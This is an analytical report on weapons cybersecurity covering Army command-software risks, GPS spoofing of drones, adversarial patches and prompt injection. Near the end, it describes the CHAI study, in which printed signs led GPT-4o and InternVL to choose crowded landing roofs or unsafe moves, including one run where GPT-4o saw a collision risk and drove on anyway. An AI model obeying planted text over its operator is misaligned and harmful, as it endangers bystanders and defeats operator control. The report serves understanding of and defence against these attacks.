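On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require. He wrote that a review had found redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected to save $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and ended up with 30.

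The office's workload also shrank, but by a smaller proportion than its civilian staff. It had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025 and removed 90 after the order. Some of the 90 had been cancelled or merged with others, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. That left 83 programmes for 30 civilians, or about 2.8 each, up from about 1.6 before the cuts. These figures count administrative staff and leave out military staff, so they are only a rough guide to the workload of the people who assess weapons.

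GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) concluded that the cuts limit how deeply and widely the office can oversee testing. The office's remaining assessors told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They thought soldiers were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A halted support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

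The assessors have a stake in cuts to their own office, and GAO did not name a security hole that anyone had missed because of them. Such a hole would be hard to find so soon, since people usually discover one only when somebody exploits it. The services' own testers are also still working. But programme offices in 2018 had shown how easily the people responsible for a weapon can believe it is secure, and DOT&E is the part of the Pentagon whose job is to check such beliefs and report to Congress.

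Some assessors also feared that the services would avoid testing by choosing a faster route called the *middle tier of acquisition*, which is meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts planned spending on the 23 most expensive such programmes at $49 billion or more. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require DOT&E to oversee them.

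In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), acting director Carroll Quade described a different approach, in which the office would find cyber vulnerabilities early, while they are cheap to fix, and use data from every stage of a weapon's life, including the contractor's own tests. But a contractor has reasons to choose easy tests, so the plan works only if enough independent people have time to examine the data.

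### Why command software matters more than one weapon

The Army is replacing the software its commanders use to direct artillery, supplies and aircraft. The new system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects weapons, sensors and soldiers' tablets on one network. It runs on Lattice, an AI-powered software platform by the defence company Anduril.

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers of NGC2. The table's last column is an inference from what each layer does, not a list of known attacks.

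| Layer | What it does | What an intruder in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Carries messages by radio and satellite | Delay or block messages |
| Infrastructure | Provides the computers and storage for the other software | Alter or stop the programs that run on it |
| Data | Gives all applications a common source of information | Show every application the same false picture |
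| Application | Gives soldiers their tools, such as maps and drone controls | Use whatever powers the tool has |

An intruder who can enter orders in a command system could reach every weapon that takes orders from it, without needing a stolen key or an exploit for each one. The system will send a false order with the same cryptographic protection as a real one, so the order will pass the weapon's check that it came from headquarters. By contrast, someone who takes over one drone may have to start again for the next model.

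The intruder may not have to give an order. Commanders decide what to attack using a shared map of friendly and enemy units. If the intruder moves an enemy symbol onto a village or deletes a friendly platoon from the map, an officer with full authority may give the wrong order in good faith. The intruder has then tampered only with the command system, but the troops and weapons under that officer carry out the order.

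People can sometimes stop such an order. For example, a howitzer crew can radio back to ask about a strange target. An autonomous drone that is out of contact will fly to the coordinates it received. How far an intruder could get in NGC2 also depends on details that the Army has not made public, such as whether an order to fire needs a second person's approval.

### The memo of 5 September 2025

Pressman (2016), in *U.S. Army Finds Its New Communications Network Is Vulnerable to Hackers*, reported on security problems in WIN-T, an earlier Army battlefield network. Combat testing had revealed vulnerabilities in the $12 billion network, and 11 combat brigades had it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Army's $12bn mobile internet network contains cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

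Anduril won a $100 million contract in July 2025 to build a prototype of NGC2 with partners including Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Microsoft. It boasted that the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that it should be treated as "very high risk". Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* describes its findings in detail.

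Chiulli's most basic complaint was that any authorised user could open every application and all of the data, whatever their security clearance or job. A spy with a clerk's password would therefore have had the same access as one with a general's. The memo covers only access to applications and information, and Reuters does not report whether every user could also give orders to weapons.

The NGC2 prototype also kept no log of what users did, so an investigator who suspected a break-in would have had no record to search. An intruder with one stolen login could have read everything and left little trace, which is why Chiulli warned of an enemy gaining "persistent undetectable access". In the weapons that GAO reviewed in 2018, the logs often showed the testers' activity, but no operator had checked them.

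The last main problem was other companies' software. The prototype ran applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessment. One contained 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had over 200 possible vulnerabilities that still needed assessing. Many of those 600 or more could turn out to be harmless, but Chiulli objected that the Army had let the applications in before checking them. "There seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system," he wrote, as quoted by Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

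The companies and the Army replied about a month later that these were early faults and that they had dealt with them. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said fixing such problems was a normal part of development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo had helped the Army decide which vulnerabilities to deal with first. He told Reuters (2025) that the Army had fixed many of them within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

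Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave the most specific explanation. According to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), he said that Lattice already had the security features, but the first prototype had not included them, and Anduril had since turned them on. He also accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith. His account confirms that the memo was right about the prototype at the time. It would also explain how Anduril fixed access and logging so fast, since turning on a finished feature is much quicker than writing one.

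Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the memo's main complaints, which were about the combined system and the applications running on it.

Soldiers were already using the prototype with real guns. An article on Anduril's website on 30 September described 26 live missions with howitzers at Fort Carson in Colorado. It is reasonable to expect faults in a prototype only weeks old, and an Army official caught these before the system spread to other divisions. Everyone who has publicly declared the faults fixed either sells the system or is responsible for buying it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December Congress was considering holding back half of the programme's development money until it had proof that the system worked.

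### What later exercises show

The 4th Infantry Division tested the prototype in monthly exercises through the following winter. After an exercise in January and February 2026, the Army's test command reported progress in all four layers, GAO says. But five months after the memo, the command's list of work for later events still included reviewing the system's vulnerabilities and working out how well it would survive new threats. GAO was auditing the programme's schedule and cost, not its security, and did not judge whether the faults in the memo had been fixed. DOT&E's annual report has no chapter on NGC2, though it covers a fiscal year that ended in September 2025, when the prototype was a few months old.

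In May the division ran a larger exercise with more than 160 field computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). The soldiers had to work through simulated cyber and electronic attacks, which the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* describes as based on real threats. This tested the system more realistically than a check of the code alone. The Army's announcement says the division fought through the attacks but omits what the attackers managed to do, the kind of detail that made the GAO's 2018 findings valuable.

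The best public information on the system's security comes from July, when about 10,000 soldiers used NGC2 in a mock battle at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By then it had more than 40 applications from over 60 companies. Army officials told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining the network, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. They had also turned away companies that could not meet the security requirements, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). If officials apply these rules consistently, they will fix the problem of unassessed software described in the memo, though scans will still miss some flaws.

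During recent testing, monitoring software detected odd behavior in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators looked into whether an intruder had compromised it. That is a clear improvement on a system that kept no record of its users' actions, and on the weapons whose operators missed intruders for weeks. But an enemy who can make a healthy application look suspicious may be able to get it switched off automatically in the middle of a battle. The Army will have to decide which applications the software can cut off without human approval.

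Soldiers complained that an earlier version of the tablet software made them enter long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the companies to change this, and soldiers now log in once while other security checks run in the background. The change was probably necessary, because people who find security unbearable will find ways around it. But if an enemy captures a tablet while its owner is logged in, the system's security depends on those background checks. Some soldiers temporarily lost parts of the system because of poor connections. Others were still learning to use the tablets and kept maps on whiteboards, which are slow but can't be altered by an intruder in the network.

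These exercises all reveal more about the network than about the AI in it. The Army expects AI to help turn data from many sources into information that commanders can use, and Axios lists inaccurate AI output among the dangers in combat, along with cyberattacks. The attacks the Army has described were on networks and radio signals. A scan of the code would not show whether an enemy could fool the AI with false reports or doctored images, without logging in.

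The Army is already expanding the system. In June it chose a common data layer, led by Anduril, for the two divisions that had been testing separate prototypes, one led by Anduril and the other by Lockheed Martin. A common layer is easier to repair than two separate ones, but a flaw in it exposes both divisions until the Army fixes it. On 30 September Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with $162.8 million to take the data layer to I Corps, the Army's headquarters for the Indo-Pacific. Two weeks later the Army announced $93.6 million for nine companies to build more applications, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

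Units in the Pacific will be thousands of miles apart and will often have weak connections or none, so the continuous scanning and quick patching that the Army relies on will be hardest to keep up there. A unit that has lost contact cannot receive a patch or a warning that the enemy has compromised one of its applications.

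## Steering drones with false navigation signals

An attacker can send a drone to the wrong place by faking the satellite signals that most long-range drones use to calculate their position. This is called *spoofing*, and it doesn't require finding a mistake in the drone's software.

### How a false position turns an aircraft

Navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS, constantly broadcast the time and their own position. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the delay gives the distance to the satellite. Three distances would fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock, but cheap clocks drift, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite to work out its clock error. The signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground, and a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. A jammer does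 this with noise. A spoofer sends imitation signals whose delays all fit some other position, and the receiver calculates that position instead of its real one.

Once a drone accepts false navigation signals, its own autopilot steers it off course. Suppose a drone is on its track, but false signals make it appear to be 100 metres to the north. The autopilot works as designed and corrects by flying 100 metres south, which leaves the drone 100 metres off its track while its instruments show no error. If the spoofer then moves the false position another metre north every second, the drone will be 700 metres off after ten minutes, without any further jump in its readings.

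Choosing where a drone comes down is harder than making it miss its target. If false signals make the drone's receiver place it 5 kilometres too far north, the drone will come down 5 kilometres south of its target. An attacker who doesn't know the target therefore can't predict what the drone will hit instead.

### The drone that Iran captured

In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone flown by the CIA, with little damage except to its undercarriage. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) recounts an Iranian engineer's explanation from an interview. He said Iran had jammed the drone's radio link, which made it switch to an autopilot that would fly it back to its base in Afghanistan using only GPS. Iran then supplied false coordinates, he said, so the drone landed in Iran as if it had reached its base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

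Shepard and colleagues, who built spoofers at the University of Texas, call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". A CIA drone should have been using the encrypted military version of GPS, which is extremely hard to forge. Some experts have suggested that if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian GPS whenever it lost the military signals, Iran could have jammed the military signals and forged the civilian ones. Whether the RQ-170 had such a fallback is still secret.

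The good condition of the aircraft fits the Iranian story, but a drone that lost contact and glided down under its autopilot might also have survived mostly intact. Both accounts could be partly true, because if Iran jammed the link, the crew might at first have blamed the lost contact on a malfunction. The drone's flight log, or the American record of its last signals, could probably show what happened, but neither is public. Both governments also had reasons to prefer their own version. Iran gained prestige from a hijacking, and the United States would rather admit that its drone broke down than that an enemy could steer it.

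### What the Texas team could and could not control

The Texas team wanted to know how hard the attack would be against a drone that used civilian GPS. Anyone can imitate civilian GPS signals because they are unencrypted and carry no proof of who sent them, as the team explained in Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*. The US Department of Homeland Security invited the team to try the attack on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was the university's unmodified Hornet Mini, an $80,000 uncrewed helicopter of a kind that police forces use.

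The helicopter hovered about 18 metres up, and the spoofer stood on a hilltop 620 metres away. The spoofer's signals closely matched the real ones at the helicopter's antenna but were stronger, so the receiver began following them without an obvious break. The team then made the false position drift, and the helicopter moved in the opposite direction. In the last three demonstrations, the helicopter dropped sharply towards the ground.

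The helicopter dropped even though it measured its height with an altimeter, which the spoofer could not affect, and ignored the height given by GPS. Its software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height before checking that prediction against the altimeter, so a false GPS reading of a climb was enough to make it descend. A drone with several accurate sensors can still go wrong if its software combines their readings with a false one.

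Across these tests and others at the university, the team gained control in all three dimensions, but only briefly. A safety pilot stood by to stop the helicopter from drifting out of control. An autopilot holds a hover by measuring each small drift and correcting it. When it receives a false position, it can no longer correct for real gusts of wind, so the spoofer's operator has to do so and must know the aircraft's true position to within metres at all times. Full control would also require a model of how the autopilot reacts and a good guess at the position it is steering toward. Shepard and colleagues concluded that it is fairly easy to make a drone crash this way but harder to control it precisely.

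The team also had an easier job than a wartime attacker would, because it owned the helicopter and knew its location and orders. In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) went on to propose a way of steering a moving drone, based on a simplified model of how it flies.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls the test the first known unequivocal demonstration that spoofing can commandeer a drone. "Commandeer" is a little strong, because the helicopter was still acting on its owner's order to hover. The spoofing diverted it but did not take it over. The test shows that Iran's method could work on a drone using civilian GPS, but not that Iran used it.

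The team estimated that more than 100 university researchers could each build a similar spoofer in a year. It also said that a cheap signal generator, sold for testing receivers, could confuse a drone but not steer it smoothly.

### Russian drones that miss their targets

Ukraine now uses spoofing as part of its everyday air defence. One of its systems, Lima, comes from Cascade Systems and costs up to about $68,000 per unit. In Infostart's *Az egész világ irigykedhet Ukrajna filléres „vaskupolájára”* (2026), the commander of Night Watch, the military unit that helped develop Lima, says the system falsifies coordinates by several kilometres so that missiles hit fields instead of their targets. His unit has also made incoming weapons calculate their position as Peru. Software can easily detect a jump of more than 10,000 kilometres, so this may work mainly by making a weapon stop using satellite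 navigation and rely on less accurate sensors.

Cascade claims that Lima disrupted more than 20,000 Shahed-type drones in about 18 months. That would be about a fifth of the roughly 91,000 long-range drones Russia launched between January 2025 and June 2026. The claim is plausible, but "disrupted" could mean anything from a brief loss of signal to a crash. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive* warns that estimates of Lima's effectiveness come from the military and the manufacturers and that nobody has verified them independently. It also relays a Wall Street Journal report that two ballistic missiles aimed at a government building in Kyiv fell into the Dnieper River after Ukraine diverted them. The report doesn't show that Night Watch chose where they landed.

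In 2024 Ukraine's air force counted drones it shot down separately from drones that were "lost", meaning that they did not reach their targets, reportedly because of electronic interference. On 2 October it reported 23 of 105 drones lost, or 22 percent, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024). On the night of 1–2 December, 50 of 110 were lost, or 45 percent (Euromaidan Press, 2024). The figures do not separate spoofing from jamming, and they may include decoys that ran out of fuel.

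The totals for 2025 are less helpful because they don't separate drones diverted by false signals from those shot down. Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) lists 54,538 launches, 7,263 hits and 47,275 interceptions. Since the hits and interceptions add up exactly to the launches, a drone that flew into an empty field because of a false signal must be counted as intercepted. Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026) gives at least 57,549 launches for January to October 2026, but a launch count doesn't show how many drones went astray either.

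Some of the lost drones flew out of Ukraine. The monitoring group Belarusian Hajun counted 395 Russian drones entering Belarus between July and December 2024, according to its *Review of military events in Belarus on December 23-January 5* (2025). Censor.NET's *At least 94 Shaheds flew into Belarus in January* (2025) reports at least 94 more the following month. In November 2024, the French newspaper Le Monde reported that Ukraine might be turning Shaheds back with false coordinates, according to NV's *Belarusian air defense downs Russian Shahed drone* (2025).

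However, the counts for Belarus probably mix diverted drones with drones on their intended route. Of the 145 that entered in December 2024, observers saw 36 leave for Ukraine or Russia and lost track of the other 109, according to Espreso's *390 Russian Shaheds enter Belarus in 2024* (2025). Of the eight that entered on 31 December, six later returned to Ukraine. They may have recovered from interference, or their crews may have planned the detour. Welsch reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII* that by late 2025 Russia was repeatedly using Belarusian territory to control drones and get around Ukrainian air defences.

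### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

Russia also jams and spoofs navigation signals, and Ukrainian drones have strayed into neighbouring countries, mostly during attacks on Russia's Baltic oil ports. The first to crash in Estonia came down in August 2025, and the head of Estonia's security police said Russian jamming might have diverted it, according to Infostart's *Háborús rémület Észtországban, ukrán drón zuhant le* (2025). In March 2026, drones came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026).

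The clearest official count comes from Estonia, whose defence minister, Martin Herem, said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered its airspace in 2026, on 12 different days up to 27 November. Six came down on Estonian territory, including one that a Romanian fighter jet shot down, according to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). Another of the six was found as debris, and nobody knows when it arrived. The true number may be higher, because Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

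Even the ownership of a stray drone can be unclear. In early November 2026, two drones entered Latvia within two days. The Latvian military decided that the first was probably a Russian Geran and the second probably Ukrainian, according to *Над Латвией за два дня пролетели российский и украинский дроны* (BB.lv, 2026). The first had flown on towards Russia, and searchers had not yet found the wreckage of the second.

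Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia redirects drones into the Baltic states on purpose, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Herem, however, thinks the drones enter by accident and lists possible causes, including mistakes in a drone's settings, technical faults and Russian air defences, electronic or otherwise.

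Jamming alone might explain many of the cases. Infostart says that a weapon without satellite signals can drift by up to 2 kilometres for every 100 it flies. Some of the Russian targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, so a drone that lost its signals early could end up about 20 kilometres off course, or more if the error grew faster than the distance. The port of Ust-Luga is only about 30 to 40 kilometres from Estonia, according to European Pravda's *Латвія повідомила про вторгнення трьох дронів у свій повітряний простір* (2026). A drone whose planned route ran close to the border could drift across it without anybody steering it there.

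Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 11 November. One flew through Lithuania, crossed Latvia from south to north and continued into Estonia. Drift is a poor explanation for what happened that night. Herem said nobody could give a well-founded explanation of why the drone that reached Estonia had left its course.

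If Russia can reliably redirect drones into Estonia, it seems to do so rarely. Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość* reports that Finland's armed forces estimated Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland in one week of March. The 39 that entered Estonia in almost eleven months equal 1.6 percent of that week's total. But a few deliberate redirections would be very hard to distinguish from the accidents.

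Russia would not need to steer drones precisely to benefit from sending them off course. In May, a drone crashed near an oil storage facility in the Latvian city of Rezekne, and the political crisis that followed ended with the prime minister announcing her resignation. A former senior official in Latvia's defence ministry told The Times that identifying who is responsible for such an incident can take days and that the uncertainty itself helps Russia, according to UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*.

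Sending drones off course is therefore routine in this war, although nobody has a good count of how many miss because of spoofing and how many because of jamming. There is far less evidence that either side can choose where a diverted drone lands. Nobody has publicly shown, in any of these cases, that an attacker picked a building and steered an enemy drone into it. Even a Ukrainian drone hitting an important building in a NATO country would be weak evidence of this, because Poland and Lithuania have warned that Russia may be collecting captured Ukrainian drones to stage such an attack itself.

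### Defences and what they leave open

Encryption makes it very hard to forge a military signal without the key. An attacker can still jam the signal, or record a genuine one and rebroadcast it slightly late, which can shift the position that the receiver calculates. The drone is also no safer than the backup navigation it uses when the signal is jammed, as the debate over the RQ-170 shows. Civilian signals could carry a digital signature, but the schemes under discussion in 2012 would have left five minutes between checks of each satellite, long enough for a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour to cover 15 kilometres.

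Russia has relied more on better antennas. An antenna made of several elements can detect the direction of a false signal and block nearly all reception from that direction, while still receiving signals from the satellites overhead. In principle, an antenna with 16 elements can block up to 15 sources, so the defender has to add transmitters in more places. Ukrainian soldiers found Chinese antennas of this general type in a Russian weapon in late 2024, and the makers of Lima responded with a new version, according to Fakti.bg. Russia then added more elements.

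Anokhin names antennas with 16 elements as one reason Russian drones hit their targets more often in 2025. The share of launches that ended in a hit rose from about 3 percent in the first two months of the year to 17 percent in December. But he also credits live video links, targets closer to the front and the large number of drones, so the antennas' contribution is unclear.

*Inertial sensors* measure how an aircraft turns and accelerates, and its computer adds up these movements to estimate where it has gone. A false radio signal cannot change the sensors' readings. But each measurement contains a small error, and the errors accumulate with distance. At the drift rate that Infostart gives, a drone could be 10 kilometres off after flying 500 kilometres.

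Inertial sensors are therefore most useful as a check on the satellite receiver. They can easily expose a false jump to Peru, because no drone could have flown there in a second, but they are much worse at exposing a slow deception. If the false position drifts by less than 2 percent of the distance flown, the computer cannot determine whether the satellite signal or its own sensors are wrong, so a spoofer could move the drone several kilometres over a long flight. The Hornet Mini carried inertial sensors, but its software kept using the false signal to correct their estimate.

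A drone can correct this drift by using a camera to recognize the ground below, as the V2U does. Errors do not build up in the same way, and a radio transmitter cannot alter the camera's view. But open water has few landmarks, and a doctored scene can mislead image-recognition software. Vito Tomasi, a managing director of the German drone maker Quantum Systems, says AI is not yet reliable enough for a drone to navigate long distances on its own, Fakti.bg reports.

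The timing of a drone's switch to its camera also matters. The V2U switches only once jamming blocks the satellite signal, and its receiver can easily detect jamming. A good spoofer sends a signal that looks healthy, so a drone that waits for the signal to fail may never switch. Comparing the camera with the satellites throughout the flight would be safer, but this takes more computing power, and the software must still choose which to use when they disagree.

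A person watching live video can also notice that the drone is over the wrong town. Anokhin says a growing share of Shahed-type drones carry cameras and modems, which let operators adjust the route in flight. This helps against spoofing but brings back the weaknesses of a radio link.

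## Images and written words that mislead a machine's vision

A drone that finds its target with a camera ignores false radio signals, but an attacker can change what the camera sees. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that a learned model misreads it. Unlike ordinary camouflage, which hides a truck from both people and machines, an adversarial pattern is designed to fool the model and may leave the truck plainly visible to people.

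### How small changes add up

A recognition model turns an image *x*, which is a list of pixel brightnesses, into a score for each kind of object. An attacker looks for a change *d* that makes the model's error on *x* + *d* as large as possible within a limit, such as a maximum change per pixel.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, and the model classifies the image as a truck if the total is above zero. A picture of a truck scores +0.6. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001 (0.01 × 0.01), but 10,000 of them lower it by 1. The score falls to −0.4 and the model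 no longer classifies the image as a truck, although each pixel has changed by only 1 percent of the full brightness range.

Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. A model that handles grainy pictures well can therefore still fail on a doctored one.

Real recognition models are not linear, but they often behave roughly linearly when an image changes only slightly, and an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to mislead it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, credit a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy with one of the founding accounts of the problem.

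An attacker outside the drone can't edit the pixels in its camera images, but he can place an *adversarial patch* in the scene, such as a printed sheet on a truck's roof. The patch is limited in area, but the attacker can print whatever he likes within it. Because the patch has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, its designers optimise it over many randomly varied pictures instead of one.

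Much of an adversarial pattern's detail is lost when the camera is far away. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) uses a 2-metre decal that is 256 dots across, and a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres of ground. The decal is therefore about 36 pixels wide in the picture, and each pixel blends a block of about seven by seven dots. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour that a computer may choose.

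### Printed patterns outdoors

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, laid printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars. They filmed the cars from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. Their detector scored how likely each car was to be an object at all, and the sheets cut the average score to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal value. A white car's score fell to 20 percent in shade and 29 percent in sun in the street, but only to 75 percent in sun in the car park. The scores of two moving cars fell to 29 and 34 percent. The team tested snow, rain and fog only by adding them to pictures, and these effects usually weakened the attack.

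The outdoor test did not compare the patterns with an ordinary sheet of paper, so some of the effect may come from covering the roof. Woo and Lee's simulations suggest that much of it does. On a standard accuracy measure, their detector scored 56 percent without a patch, 20 percent with a random pattern on the roof and 6 percent with an optimised one. The random pattern alone therefore caused a loss of about 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised one. The table of outdoor results in their paper repeats figures from Du's team, which it credits, so it is not a second field test.

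Shrestha and colleagues compared each of their decals with a control of the same size, which made the results look much less impressive. Against four detectors, which draw boxes around objects, the optimised pattern raised the failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control. It did better against some models that label every pixel. The team detected no effect in a physical test of printed decals, but the test was too imprecise to rule out the 12.1 percent success rate predicted in simulation, since the true rate could have been as high as 13.3 percent. They cite an earlier study by Hartnett and colleagues, who also printed patches, found the attack substantially harder from overhead and concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work suggested.

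Patches work better up close. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest results when the wearer stood 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera, and its tests covered angles of only up to 30 degrees to either side. An attack drone needs to recognise its target from much farther away.

The best evidence on real drones also comes from short range. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a person by camera. The drone's software draws a box around the person, and the drone keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. The team printed an umbrella with a pattern that makes the software draw the box around a small part of the umbrella instead. The drone then reacts as if the person had walked away, and flies closer. An object looks twice as wide at half the distance, so if the box shrinks to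 half its width, a drone 12 metres away will fly to 6 metres to restore the box's size.

The team flew three commercial drones ten times each without knowing how their software worked. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in six flights. It came within 6 metres in three flights and never crashed. Of two lighter drones, which follow at about 2 metres, one crashed in six flights and the other in eight. With only ten flights, six successes are consistent with a true rate of about 26 to 88 percent. Only one of the team's umbrellas worked on these drones. The paper's 100 percent success rates come from tests in which a person carried the drone by hand and it ran a model the team had a copy of.

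The patterns work much better when the attacker has a copy of the model. On the models they were designed for, the team's more aggressive patterns succeeded in 54 percent of video frames, averaged over lenient and strict definitions of success. On other models, they succeeded in 4 percent. The rates for a simpler set of patterns, one of which happened to look like a standing person, were 34 and 13 percent. An enemy could copy the model from a wrecked drone with an unencrypted computer, like the one at Zaporizhzhia, but the next batch of drones may carry a retrained model that reacts differently.

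The umbrella would be useful for capturing a surveillance drone and studying its software. It would not protect anyone from a drone carrying explosives, since that drone is supposed to fly closer.

### Signs that a machine follows as orders

Some newer robots and drones use a *vision-language model*, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. Other software then turns an answer such as "stop" into movement. Because the model can read, an attacker may be able to give it written orders. *Prompt injection* means placing text or images in a model's input that it follows as if they were its operator's instructions. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a sign in the camera's view could serve as a prompt injection.

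The researchers assumed an attacker who could show the vehicle a sign but could not touch it or break into its software. The attacker could test signs on the same model beforehand and knew what instructions the owner had given it. The researchers used a second language model to suggest short phrases, then searched for the combination of words and colours that worked across many pictures of similar scenes.

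The team tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, which anyone can download. In the first task, a drone making an emergency landing chose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the second, a drone program called CloudTrack looked for a particular police car. In the third, a driving program called DriveLM decided what to do in situations such as a crossing with pedestrians on it. The team then tested printed signs on a small robot car with another robot vehicle blocking its way. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use pictures the team had not used to design the signs.

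| Task | Answer the attacker wanted | GPT-4o, without and with sign | InternVL, without and with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | The crowded roof | 0%, 71% | 22%, 52% |
| Finding a police car | The wrong car | 0%, 91% | 15%, 67% |
| Driving | An unsafe move | 2%, 82% | 33%, 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | Drive on | 4%, 88% | 17%, 54% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | Drive on | 4%, 93% | 17%, 42% |

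InternVL often gave the wrong answer even when no sign was present, so adding signs raised its rate of wrong answers in the driving test by only 18 points. GPT-4o made few mistakes without a sign but was easier to mislead. Burbano and colleagues suggest this is probably because it reads text better. If they are right, a more capable model may be more exposed to this attack, unless its makers train it to resist.

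A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task, a poorly worded sign in optimised colours misled GPT-4o 6 percent of the time, a well-worded sign in plain colours 26 percent, and a well-worded sign in optimised colours 73 percent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand them.

In one robot-car run, GPT-4o wrote that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but chose to go forward anyway because the sign suggested that this was safe.

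The drones in this study flew only in a simulator, where a sign on the dangerous roof drew the drone to it in 92 percent of runs. The real vehicle was a small robot tested indoors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better or worse. The attacker in the study also knew the owner's instructions, which an enemy may not. The results show that widely used models have this weakness, but are a poor guide to how often such an attack would work on a battlefield.

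### Why the fault is hard to remove

Meta and Modular fixed the ShadowMQ flaw in their AI servers by switching to messages that carry only data. Nobody can do the same for a vision-language model, because it converts the picture and the owner's instructions into the same kind of internal code and processes them together. Nothing in that code reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are only part of the scene. Training a model to prioritise its owner's instructions makes that behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

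Filtering out all the writing in a picture would stop the attack, but it would also make the model much less useful. A self-driving car, for example, needs to understand a road worker's handwritten sign. Burbano and colleagues also doubt that a robot could accept instructions only from people it can authenticate, since it can't identify in advance who will instruct it on a public street or in a disaster zone. They conclude that the robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission, but the same model that the sign misled would have to make that judgement.

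Their objection to authentication is weaker for weapons. A weapon should take orders only from its own side, so its makers could block out any writing the camera picks up and lose less than carmakers would. But the weapon would then also miss the word "PRESS" on a vest.

Training a model to refuse orders written on signs would also fail to stop the police-car attack, in which a sign bearing a police department's name made the model mistake a civilian car for a police car. People fall for false markings too, but a person might question why a sports car had police markings.

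### What protects weapons now

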